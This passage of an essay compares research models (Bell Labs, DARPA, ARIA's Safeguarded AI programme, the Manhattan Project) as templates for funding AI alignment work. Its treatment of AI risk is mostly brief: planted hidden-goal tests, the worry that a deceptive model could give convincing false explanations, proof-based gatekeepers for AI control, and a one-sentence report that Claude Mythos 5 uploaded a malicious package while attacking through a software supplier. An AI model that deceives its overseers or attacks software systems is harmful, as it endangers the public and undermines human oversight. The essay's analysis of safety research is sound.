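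Without such access, outside experts have a strong reason to join the companies. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) lists economists and philosophers who recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and suggests that access may tempt them even more than the pay. Each move may help a lab's research, but it also leaves fewer independent experts to judge that research.

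*Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) proposes reviving corporate research with about ten new laboratories, each inside a company that supplies practical problems and current technology. Each laboratory would have about $120 million a year, $100 million from government or philanthropy and $20 million from the company. (Tsao calls the company's share 20%, though it is a sixth of the budget.) The laboratory's leaders would choose the research. After about ten years, judges would compare the laboratories' contributions to public science, ignoring any profit to the host companies, and renew only the best seven or eight.

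Tsao thinks AT&T could give its research away because it was a monopoly. This gives AT&T too much credit, since it took the 1956 settlement to free its patents. Tsao's proposal would let researchers work on a company's problems without depending on its profits, but it wasn't designed for AI safety and would need changes. Ten years is too long to wait before judging the research if the forecasts of short AI timelines are roughly right. Twenty million dollars a year wouldn't influence Anthropic, so the funder should ask for access to unreleased models and a right to publish instead. Judges who reward the most disruptive discoveries might also reward the ones that make AI more dangerous.

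### What a safety team could copy

A frontier lab could apply Morton's rule now by putting some safety researchers next to the people who train the models, but under a manager who has no release date to meet. At Anthropic, the alignment and reinforcement learning teams already work together on environments, so they are already partly close. Keeping the researchers separate would be harder, because the company would have to let them continue their own work during the next emergency. The lab could also reserve computing power for them. *The Next Bell Labs*, an essay proposing a broad research laboratory inside a frontier AI company, suggests setting aside 15% of the computing hours in a designated budget for exploratory work. Someone senior would also need to do what Kelly did, which was to argue with the operating managers until they used the results.

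Managers who make these promises can also break them, so lasting protection has to come from outside the company. A government could require every frontier lab to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety research, or to pay into a common fund for it, so that no company would fall behind by doing its part. This would be the closest equivalent to the telephone bills that funded Bell Labs. Similar rules could guarantee outside judges and some right to publish. More time would also require a rule that binds every lab, since Anthropic found even six weeks expensive on its own.

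No funder or law can make a misaligned model's faults as obvious as a dead telephone line, or ensure that discoveries about neural networks help only with safety. This limits how much of Bell Labs' freedom is worth copying, because Shockley's group could follow a puzzle for two years and still easily tell whether an amplifier worked, but a safety team with the same freedom could be wrong for just as long without finding out. The team would need an artificial check, such as the hidden-goal exercise that Google DeepMind recommends, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

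## DARPA-style programmes and the British attempt at one for AI safety

Intervening in research is a large part of a manager's job at DARPA, the US military's research agency, whereas a scientist at Bell Labs could follow a puzzle for years before a manager stepped in. DARPA has no laboratories and instead pays universities and companies to work towards a goal that one of its officials has chosen. It can stop paying them when the work goes badly. In 2023 Britain launched a similar agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One of its first programmes, Safeguarded AI, aimed to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Less than two years after publishing the plan, ARIA cancelled a central part of it because AI had advanced faster than expected.

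### What a programme manager does

The US government founded DARPA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to "prevent technological surprise". In *ARPA*, the technology policy scholar Erica Fuchs (2019) contrasts it with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds good biomedical scientists and lets them choose what to study and how. DARPA instead starts from a mission and gives its own staff power over the projects.

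According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, DARPA has roughly 100 programme managers and about $3 billion a year, or about $30 million per manager. The managers are scientists and engineers on loan from universities or industry for three to five years. To fund a project, a manager has to convince only two people, the head of their office and the director of the agency.

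George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, left a list of questions that managers still answer when they propose a programme:

1. What are you trying to do? (Explain it without jargon.)
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
4. Who cares? If you succeed, what difference will it make?
5. What are the risks?
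6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final exams that will show whether you are succeeding?

A manager who wants a tool that can find a hidden goal in an AI model might pay six teams to try different methods. After a year, she could set an exam in which every team gets the same 20 models and has to work out which ones have a planted goal. She could then drop the three weakest teams, give their money to the others, and introduce a team with a good method for reading activations to one that is better at designing tests. Like any proxy task, the exam could mislead her.

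DARPA also runs prize contests, in which it eliminates teams more openly. The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* describes one for AI systems that find and fix faults in software. Dozens of teams entered, and the seven that reached the final won $2 million each.

DARPA's programme managers do more than choose winners. *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (Fuchs, 2010), a study of DARPA's microelectronics office between 1992 and 2008, found that managers kept in constant contact with researchers and noticed themes emerging in several places at once. They matched these themes to military needs, connected groups that didn't know about each other, and set competing technologies against one another. This informal practice survived large changes to the agency's formal organisation. Fuchs thinks the many people who believed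 DARPA had died under Tony Tether, its director for most of the 2000s, missed it.

An alignment programme could use someone in this role, for instance to keep the different specialists working on debate in touch.

### When the model suits a field

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the essential parts of the model are a flexible organisation and managers with the authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They recommend it for "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". A technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. On a nascent S-curve, it is still in the first slow stage, where a little money may bring the fast stage forward. An innovation system is inefficient if good ideas fail to get money or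 to reach the people who could use them.

Alignment fits this description fairly well. It has a practical mission, most of its methods are immature, and frontier labs have commercial reasons to neglect some of the important questions. Heilmeier's first question is awkward for the field, because Soares complained that nobody could yet say clearly what they were trying to do.

Disagreement about the goal may matter less at DARPA than elsewhere, because a manager needs only two approvals, not the agreement of the whole field, and the agency can let several managers bet on different statements of the problem. A committee of alignment researchers might never agree to put most of its money into debate or into formal proofs, but one manager can commit a programme to either for four years and then leave. The danger is that a confident manager replaces a confused problem with a clear but irrelevant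 one, and the teams then pass every test set for them.

### How good is the evidence?

DARPA's admirers usually point to its famous successes. *Cloning DARPA Successfully* reports that people credit it with everything from the internet to the personal computer and the laser. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* adds an early effort on mRNA vaccines, which grew out of the ideas of programme manager Dan Wattendorf. These examples show that the model can work, but not how often, since they leave out the programmes that produced nothing. Other organisations also contributed to the successes, such as Bell Labs, which did much of the early work on lasers.

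A fair test would compare what researchers achieved in a DARPA-style programme with what they would have done with the same money under ordinary grants. DARPA managers look for promising fields and capable people, who might have done well anyway, and the benefits often appear decades later in companies that DARPA never funded. Goldstein and Narayanamurti's comparison of offices at the US Department of Energy is about the best evidence available, but careful selection could explain much of ARPA-E's advantage.

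The record of copies is mixed too. *A New Model for Philanthropy?* counts ARPA-E and IARPA, which serves the intelligence agencies, as successes, but reports that governments have found it hard to create others, including at the Department of Homeland Security. When the White House proposed a health version in 2021, The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* reported that it would copy DARPA's limited terms for staff, meant to keep people in a hurry, and its freedom to start and stop funding at a moment's notice. An agency can easily write these rules down, but it may find it harder to recruit 100 people with good enough judgement to be trusted with them.

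### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA has already run one large programme on a problem close to alignment. Its Explainable AI programme (XAI), which David Gunning designed, ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to produce machine learning systems that users could understand, manage and trust to the right degree. The best systems of the time, deep neural networks, were also the hardest to explain, and DARPA wanted explanations that didn't reduce performance much.

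Eleven teams built systems, while a twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The teams worked on two kinds of military problem. In one, an analyst must decide whether to believe an AI system that has picked something out of a mass of images or other data. In the other, an operator must decide when to rely on an autonomous machine. Every team had to test its explanations on people. A typical study gave some people the AI's answer alone and others the answer with an explanation, then compared how well the two groups did the task and predicted what the AI would do. More than 10,000 people took part during the programme, most of them online.

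Gunning, Vorm, Wang and colleagues reviewed the programme's results in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when a task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations that took too much effort to follow could make people perform worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases. One team found that letting users give the system advice raised their trust more than explanations alone did. No single technique worked for every user and every task.

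These findings are modest, but the field might not have produced them on its own. DARPA made user studies a condition of funding, whereas few of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues later classified included one. This is the best argument for Heilmeier's exams. But the exam had a gap that matters a lot for alignment. A user study can show that an explanation helps people on today's tasks without showing that it accurately describes what the network does, and a deceptive system might give its users very satisfying explanations.

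Gunning's successor, Matt Turek, ended the programme by collecting its software and other results in a public toolkit. The toolkit includes methods such as RISE, which blocks out random parts of an image to see which parts change the AI's answer. Much of this work dealt with image classifiers and game-playing agents, but attention soon moved to large language models, where blocking out pixels doesn't help. The programme also helped to fund David Bau and his colleagues at MIT, who studied what individual units inside image networks respond to. Bau later became a leading researcher in the mechanistic interpretability of language models. His more fundamental question stayed relevant for longer than the tools did, though one case can't show that this is generally true of fundamental research.

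### The 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA appointed David Dalrymple, a software engineer who usually goes by "davidad", as programme director (its term for a programme manager) of Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million, about twice that of UK AISI's Alignment Project.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from the familiar problem that ordinary tests reveal little about what a model will do when someone asks it a different question or builds it into a larger system.

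He wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in a whole family of them. Write I for the set of starting conditions that experts consider plausible, and C for any one of them. The guarantee is then

for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p

where p is a limit that people have agreed to accept. A test estimates the probability of harm for the cases the testers thought of, whereas this bound holds for all the cases in I, including those nobody tried.

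The programme needed a world model, a specification and a verifier. For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model is a mathematical description of demand, weather, power stations and failing lines, including the uncertainty about each. The specification states what counts as harm and how much risk of it is acceptable, for instance a 1% chance of a blackout. The verifier checks a proof that the AI system, operating in that world model, meets the specification. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper, because an AI system could act only within limits that had been proved safe.

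Nobody can check every possible future of a grid, so one method of proof instead gives each state of the grid a risk score that is never below zero. Every blackout must score at least 1, and from any other state, the average score one step later must be no higher than the current score. Then the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most the starting score, so a grid that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of a blackout, however long it runs. (If the chance were higher, the average score would eventually rise above 0.01, since every blackout scores at least 1.) Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Finding one may take an enormous search, which an AI can do, but checking one is much easier and doesn't require anybody to trust the AI.

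The proof can be trusted only as far as the world model is accurate. If the model leaves out hackers, they could still black out the country even though the certificate is correct. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, and needed a language precise enough for proofs but readable by engineers who aren't mathematicians.

He divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection. The first would build the language and the proof checker, in response to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. In the second, a single non-profit organisation would adapt frontier models to help write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. This addressed the objection that such systems could never compete with ordinary AI. The third would deploy a gatekeeper in a real industry to counter the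 claim that nobody would use one.

Much of the first area was basic research. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. But after feedback on his first draft, Dalrymple brought forward the early work on applications so that likely users could influence the theory from near the start. He described the users' contribution as "use-inspired", and this was a deliberate attempt to do research in Pasteur's quadrant.

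Dalrymple's larger hope was political. He thought AI powers might agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if the research would take less than about 15 years and would give them more than about 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. If the wait were longer or the rewards smaller, he thought each would do better by racing ahead. A successful demonstration was meant to convince them that both conditions held. He expected ARIA's kind of research to pay off in three to ten years.

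### What ARIA cancelled

ARIA (2025) planned to fund the machine learning area in two stages. It first offered grants to up to five small teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One organisation would then receive £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. ARIA asked for applications by 1 October 2025.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) gives Dalrymple's account of what happened as the deadline approached. Over the previous year every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon appear in ordinary frontier models, and told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"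 Dalrymple had not realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

More changes followed over the next few months:

| Part of the 2024 plan | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|
| Language, world models and proof checker | Kept it, widened its aims and added the £18 million |
| Machine learning at one new non-profit | Cancelled it before choosing an organisation |
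| Applications in industries such as energy and medicine | Let the early projects finish, dropped the next round and turned to cybersecurity |

ARIA gave a different reason for changing the applications. It had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, so a gatekeeper could be the safer way to give people access. By 2026 it considered this assumption false. Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before the launch, took over as director. In the new plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

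### From guarded AI to verified software

The new plan is to build tools that let large numbers of AI agents do formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software or hardware meets its specification. The obstacle used to be the labour required. According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. That is about 340 lines per person per year.

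AI may greatly reduce the work of formal verification, and a small trusted program can check each proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which language models had to write both a program and its proof. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. These results are promising, but most of the tasks are much smaller than verifying an operating system, so they don't show that the models are ready for work on that scale.

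ARIA argues for starting with cybersecurity because people can, at least in principle, specify completely how software should behave. Hackers look for behaviour that the designers didn't intend, so a proof that rules out all such behaviour leaves them nothing to find. An earlier DARPA programme gave this argument some support when verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

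The claim covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", which excludes phishing, badly configured systems and attacks through software suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The worst of the Anthropic incidents falls outside the claim, because Claude Mythos 5 was attacking through a supplier when it uploaded its malicious package to a public software site.

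The new projects run in cycles of eight weeks, much shorter than the usual time between DARPA milestones. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and in the last week the builders study the attack and agree a new target with ARIA. Targets can become more ambitious as AI improves, which is a direct response to what went wrong with the first plan. The short cycle also leaves little room for a question that takes a year to answer, though the theory projects run separately.

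ARIA set aside £20 million for this work and planned to fund three to six building teams at roughly £2.5–3.5 million each. By October 2026 it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In late November ARIA's *Funding* still listed the call as open, and ARIA was due to answer the latest applicants on the 30th. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

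Most people would now call cybersecurity a reasonable choice of problem. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

### Did ARIA correct the plan or abandon it?

On a favourable reading, ARIA did what a DARPA-style agency is meant to do. A normal funder would probably have awarded the £18 million, because it had advertised the grant and applicants had worked on it for months. ARIA stopped within weeks of realising that the work might be unnecessary, explained why in public, and moved the money to tools that should become more useful as AI improves. It also kept supporting basic research. In August 2026 it still listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active, including one on supermartingale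 certificates, and the other seven may just have reached the end of their grants. Cybersecurity should also give the theorists quicker feedback than a power grid would.

On the less favourable reading, ARIA gave up the question that made the programme alignment research. The 2024 plan was to prove something about what an AI system does in the world, whereas verifying a firewall only proves something about the firewall. A verified firewall may stop a misaligned AI from breaking into a water company, which is worth doing, but it does not make the AI pursue what its developers intend. The original programme was supposed to reduce the need to rely on AI systems being aligned and steerable. Ammann lists among the programme's open questions how far its approach depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable, and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

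The theorists may still produce the languages and certificates that a gatekeeper needs, and Ammann wants to return to energy, transport and medicine as the tools mature. But the plan to test a gatekeeper in industry has lost its funding and most of its time. In one project, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. ARIA is letting such projects finish and considered extending a few, but it dropped the next round of funding.

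The favourable reading seems right about the machine learning grant, at least for the parts that frontier labs were going to build anyway. Companies will train models that write proofs because those models are commercially useful. It is less clear that they will train controllers designed to be easy to verify, since customers pay for performance, so that part of the work may now have no sponsor. The less favourable reading seems right about the applications. A power company has little reason to be the first to try an unproven kind of safety certificate, so a public agency that could wait for results was the natural funder.

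A programme manager could also cancel almost any alignment project lasting more than a year or two on the grounds that "frontier AI will soon do this by default". That is a good reason to stop a project meant to provide a skill, such as finding proofs or writing code, but a bad reason to stop one meant to provide grounds for trusting the result, because a more capable model makes that problem harder. The manager could check which of the two a project provides before stopping it.

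The pivot also provides little evidence about exams, because no team failed one. It happened because Dalrymple, the programme's manager, changed his forecast and two senior colleagues trusted him. That made the decision fast, but the outcome depended heavily on whether he had read the trend correctly, which so far he appears to have done.

### One organisation for one goal

The £18 million grant would have created something close to a focused research organisation. Funders set up these non-profits to solve one well-defined technical problem, usually over about five years, with full-time scientists and engineers under a single leader. The problem is typically too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a start-up. Convergent Research, an American non-profit, has launched several, one of which develops Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs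 that a computer can check. Alignment researchers use Lean, but its developers have a wider purpose than alignment.

ARIA wanted a single organisation to host the entire machine learning agenda and to set new standards of governance and security, because the technology might be dangerous if it worked. One team would have been easier to secure than a dozen university groups, and its members could have talked every day instead of every few months.

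But a focused research organisation is hard to redirect because it hires all its people for one goal, whereas DARPA can end one contract and expand another. If ARIA had made the award on schedule in late 2025, the new director would have spent the first months recruiting specialists to build abilities that ARIA already expected from the next frontier models.

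## The Manhattan Project: parallel bets against a deadline

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had one goal and a deadline, much like the organisation ARIA nearly funded. Its leaders paid for several methods at once, started building factories before the researchers had finished, and reassigned people when a method failed. The National Park Service dates the official start to 13 August 1942. On 16 July 1945, less than three years later, the project set off a test bomb in the New Mexico desert.

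Vannevar Bush, who later made the case for undirected basic research, helped run this practical programme. In June 1942, according to the Department of Energy, his research office and the Army divided the work: civilians kept the research, and the Army took over all large-scale work. From September, Bush chaired a committee that the Nuclear Museum describes as "a sort of board of directors" for General Leslie Groves, the officer in command. Groves hired companies such as DuPont to design and build the plants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs.

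### What the scientists knew at the start

When a neutron hits an atom of uranium-235, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other atoms, the reaction sustains itself. Physicists tracked their progress toward a self-sustaining reaction with k, the average number of new neutrons that each free neutron produces. In autumn 1941, Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, which was experimenting with large stacks of graphite and uranium oxide, put k at about 0.87. At that value, 100 neutrons lead to 87, those lead to 76, and the reaction dies out.

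Henry Smyth, a physicist on the project, wrote its official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945). He recalled that everyone expected purer materials and better arrangements to raise k, but nobody was certain it would pass 1. In his view, physicists almost completely understood the general theory of this kind of chain reaction by the end of 1941, but they still lacked many of the numbers and most of the technology.

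Fermi's team produced a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942. By then, the project's leaders had decided to go straight from research to full-scale production (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

A bomb needed much more concentrated material than Fermi's reactor did. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and is only about 1% heavier. In December 1941 Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, reported that he could collect one microgram of uranium-235 an hour. At that rate, a kilogram would take about 114,000 years. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Chemists could separate it from uranium, but they knew very little else about it.

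Nobody knew how much of either material a bomb would need. In October 1942 Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was, expecting an error of 25 or 50 per cent. They told him it was right to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

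The Manhattan Project at least had a clear goal, because everyone agreed on what a working bomb would do and they could check whether they had one by detonating it.

### Building every promising method

In spring 1942 the project's five methods of producing material for a bomb looked equally promising. James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy on the project, warned Bush that unforeseen delays might set any of them back by six months or a year. If they dropped some methods now, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves later made it a rule to "build both" if one method was good and another was promising, because time mattered more than money.

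Four kinds of plant eventually produced material for the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives their costs to the end of 1945:

| Method | How it worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter uranium passed slightly faster through very fine filters | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bent the paths of lighter atoms more sharply | $478 million |
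| Thermal diffusion | Lighter uranium collected near the hot side of a narrow gap | $16 million |
| Plutonium production | Reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists extracted | $390 million |

Some of these methods had backups of their own. The plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, used graphite to slow their neutrons. The project spent another $27 million on plants for heavy water, which could do the same job, in case graphite proved unsuitable. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that nobody used the heavy water on a large scale during the war.

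Groves also overlapped steps that engineers normally take in order. DuPont designed and built Hanford while scientists were still working out its processes and engineers were testing its equipment. Groves later wrote that the project could "never afford the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step" before starting the next.

### Why three weak bets can be worth the money

Suppose three methods each have a 40% chance of working within two years, and the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so trying them all at once gives you about a 78% chance that at least one works in that time.

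You could also try the methods one at a time and stop at the first success. You would still have a 78% chance of success, but you might need six years. On average, you would try about two methods over nearly four years, at about two-thirds of the cost of trying all three. The parallel approach makes sense if getting an answer about two years sooner is worth the extra money.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the total American cost of the Second World War at about $300 billion. The whole $2 billion project cost about as much as nine days of war, averaged over the 45 months the country was fighting. Officials who thought a bomb might shorten the war therefore had little reason to save money by building one fewer plant.

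Each extra method helps less than the one before. In this example, a fourth would add about nine percentage points and a fifth about five. According to Lenfle, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of adding another falls quickly after three or four. One of them, Richard Nelson, who later studied Bell Labs, recommended parallel development when nobody knows enough to choose a method with confidence and there is too little time to try each in turn. When time mattered less, he thought it better to do more background research first.

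The calculation is much less encouraging when all the methods depend on the same assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each method has an 80% chance of working, and if it is false, none can work. Each method still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 78% to just under 50%. Adding more methods cannot raise it above 50%, so a manager in this position should test the assumption before funding more of them.

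The bomb project relied on assumptions of this kind. *Manhattan District History*, the official history of Los Alamos, records that in April 1943 nobody had confirmed that fission caused by fast neutrons releases as many new neutrons as fission caused by slow ones, or that the new neutrons appear quickly enough (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). If either assumption was wrong, an efficient explosion might have been impossible, whatever material the plants produced. Physicists considered this extremely unlikely. An early experiment soon settled the question of timing, but they did not check the number of neutrons from fast fission until 1944.

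Another doubt concerned only plutonium. Nobody had measured how many neutrons its fission releases until July 1943, when Los Alamos physicists used a barely visible speck of plutonium to find that the number was slightly higher than for uranium-235. This was a relief, because the project had already decided to build Hanford.

### From competing methods to one production line

By spring 1944 neither of the two big uranium plants could enrich uranium well enough. In June Oppenheimer suggested thermal diffusion, a method that the project's leaders had rejected at the start and the Navy had been developing separately. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants would work better if they started with its output. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 uranium was going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion,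 then electromagnetic separation.

Lenfle thinks this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb, although the thermal diffusion plant accounted for less than 1% of the project's cost. He uses it to correct the usual view that parallel research is a race in which managers wait to see who wins. Groves and Oppenheimer had run the project that way until mid-1944 and reached a dead end. They escaped by combining methods, including one they had rejected, and moving people from one method to another.

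The uranium methods were unusually easy to combine. Each increased the proportion of the lighter isotope in the uranium it was fed, so one plant's product could go straight into the next. Two approaches to a scientific problem can seldom be combined so easily, and even in this project the uranium and plutonium programmes had to continue separately to the end.

### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos first planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium. It would fire one piece of the material into another, and together they would be large enough for an explosive chain reaction. But if a stray neutron started the reaction while the pieces were still coming together, the bomb would fizzle. The designers could reduce this risk by firing faster or by getting rid of stray neutrons.

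The plutonium gun had to fire at 3,000 feet per second, close to the limit for any gun. Radiation from plutonium also knocks neutrons out of light elements, so chemists had to reduce some impurities to less than one part per million. Los Alamos put most of its early effort into the plutonium gun because a uranium version would be easier to make afterwards.

Plutonium atoms also sometimes split on their own, which releases more neutrons. In plutonium made with a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, this happened too rarely to matter. Physicists studying a different design, a uranium hydride bomb, had been measuring how uranium absorbs slow neutrons. The hydride bomb was a bad idea, but their measurements suggested that an atom can absorb a neutron without splitting. If plutonium-239 did this in a reactor, it would become plutonium-240, which might split on its own far more often.

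In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium made in a reactor, a small one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples made in cyclotrons. Plutonium from Hanford would be worse, because it would absorb more neutrons and so contain more plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often than plutonium-239. The physicists kept measuring until July and got the same result. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another huge separation plant, which they had no time to build. According to the Department of Energy, the project gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July.

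The project made plutonium in separate plants as insurance in case the uranium plants failed, but its plans for both materials relied on the gun design. It now had too little uranium for a gun bomb and no bomb design that could use the plutonium on its way.

Since 1943 a small group at Los Alamos had been working on a backup to the gun design. In this method, called implosion, explosives all round a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction can start. Implosion is much faster than a gun, so stray neutrons have less time to start the reaction too early. It became a higher priority after the mathematician John von Neumann suggested in late 1943 that a faster implosion would also be more efficient, but in summer 1944 it still looked unlikely to work.

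Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in about two weeks. He created one division under Robert Bacher to study the physics of implosion and another under George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. Theorists began attending the experimental groups' meetings to help with problems as they arose. Work on the uranium gun, by now a fairly simple engineering job, continued as before. In case the measurements were wrong, Oppenheimer told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart the cancelled work without losing more than a month.

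### Basic research with a year to go

The implosion group needed physics that hardly anyone had studied. Solid metal seems impossible to compress in everyday life, and nobody had much experience with pressures high enough to compress it noticeably. The equations were too hard to solve by hand, so from spring 1944 the theorists used IBM calculating machines.

The squeeze also had to be almost perfectly even. Explosives normally send a wave outwards from the point where they go off, but the bomb needed a wave that closed in from every side. Early photographs of collapsing cylinders showed jets of metal shooting ahead of the rest, and at first the researchers could not rule out that the jets were an optical illusion. They developed several ways to observe the collapse, including X-rays, magnetic measurements and a radioactive source. Others designed "lenses", arrangements of explosives that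 would reshape the wave.

This was use-inspired basic research, much like Bardeen and Brattain's study of surfaces after their amplifier failed, but the deadline left little time for curiosity. Hawkins and colleagues admit that the metallurgists could not study plutonium as thoroughly as scientists would have liked, because the project needed usable methods quickly. Smyth described a similar compromise in Chicago, where researchers chose the problems most likely to give useful results soon but still tried to find general principles.

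The hydride work is a reason not to drop every project that seems unlikely to succeed. The weapon failed, but work on it gave physicists grounds to expect plutonium-240. Later measurements would probably have exposed the problem anyway, though physicists might have had less warning of its cause.

By March 1945 the laboratory had settled on an implosion design, but a team at the California Institute of Technology kept working on an alternative in case it failed. The July test released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT. The Army dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

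The parallel approach protected the project against a failure of implosion. In his revised timetable of August 1944, Groves promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year, so the Army would still have had some bombs, though fewer, if implosion had failed. The project shows how parallel bets can save a programme. We can't infer from it how often they do, because it is a single case and people study it largely because it succeeded.

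### Half a million workers and a secret budget

The project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. The National Park Service puts it at more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars. Oak Ridge, where the uranium plants stood, received 63% of the money and Hanford received 21%. Los Alamos and research and development elsewhere each received 4%.

Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but far more people took part over the course of the project because turnover was high. At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workforce left every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945, or roughly one in 250 Americans. At most a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos and its related sites at any one time.

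Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Anyone who proposes a new Manhattan Project, for AI alignment or anything else, should therefore explain what would correspond to the factories. If a problem mainly needs better ideas, the relevant comparison may be Los Alamos, which received 4% of the project's spending.

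Wellerstein also doubts the project is a good model for running research. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), he argues that secrecy affected every part of it. Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds under his own control, because Bush thought defending the request before Congress would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, including then-Senator Harry Truman. In December 1942, Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final cost.

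Secrecy probably did not cause most of that increase. Bush made his guess two months after the Chicago scientists told Groves that their estimate of the material needed could be off by a factor of ten, so nobody could have produced a reliable budget. But because of secrecy, hardly anyone outside the project could ask whether it was still worth the money as the cost rose.

It also made it easier for the purpose to change. The scientists had begun because they feared a German bomb, and at first they thought of their own as a deterrent. Germany never set up a serious programme to produce a bomb. In August 1944 Groves and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, agreed that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready, which made Japan the probable target. The people in charge increasingly assumed they would use the bomb. Near the end, some of the Chicago scientists tried to start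 a discussion of this change, but Wellerstein reports that nobody in power took their proposals seriously. Fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy on the bomb. Meanwhile, Soviet spies had penetrated the project deeply.

Lenfle thinks parallel research needs leaders who can see the whole programme and move resources quickly. This is convincing, since nobody without that authority could have joined the uranium plants together or reorganised Los Alamos in two weeks. But so few people could see the whole programme that few were in a position to object when its original purpose disappeared. ARIA also changed course quickly, but it explained its reasons in public.

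### Conditions to check before copying it

The project's leaders started with a known principle. Smyth wrote that by the end of 1941, people working on the problem generally accepted that a bomb was very probably possible. They already agreed on what the problem was, so they could argue about how to separate uranium isotopes.

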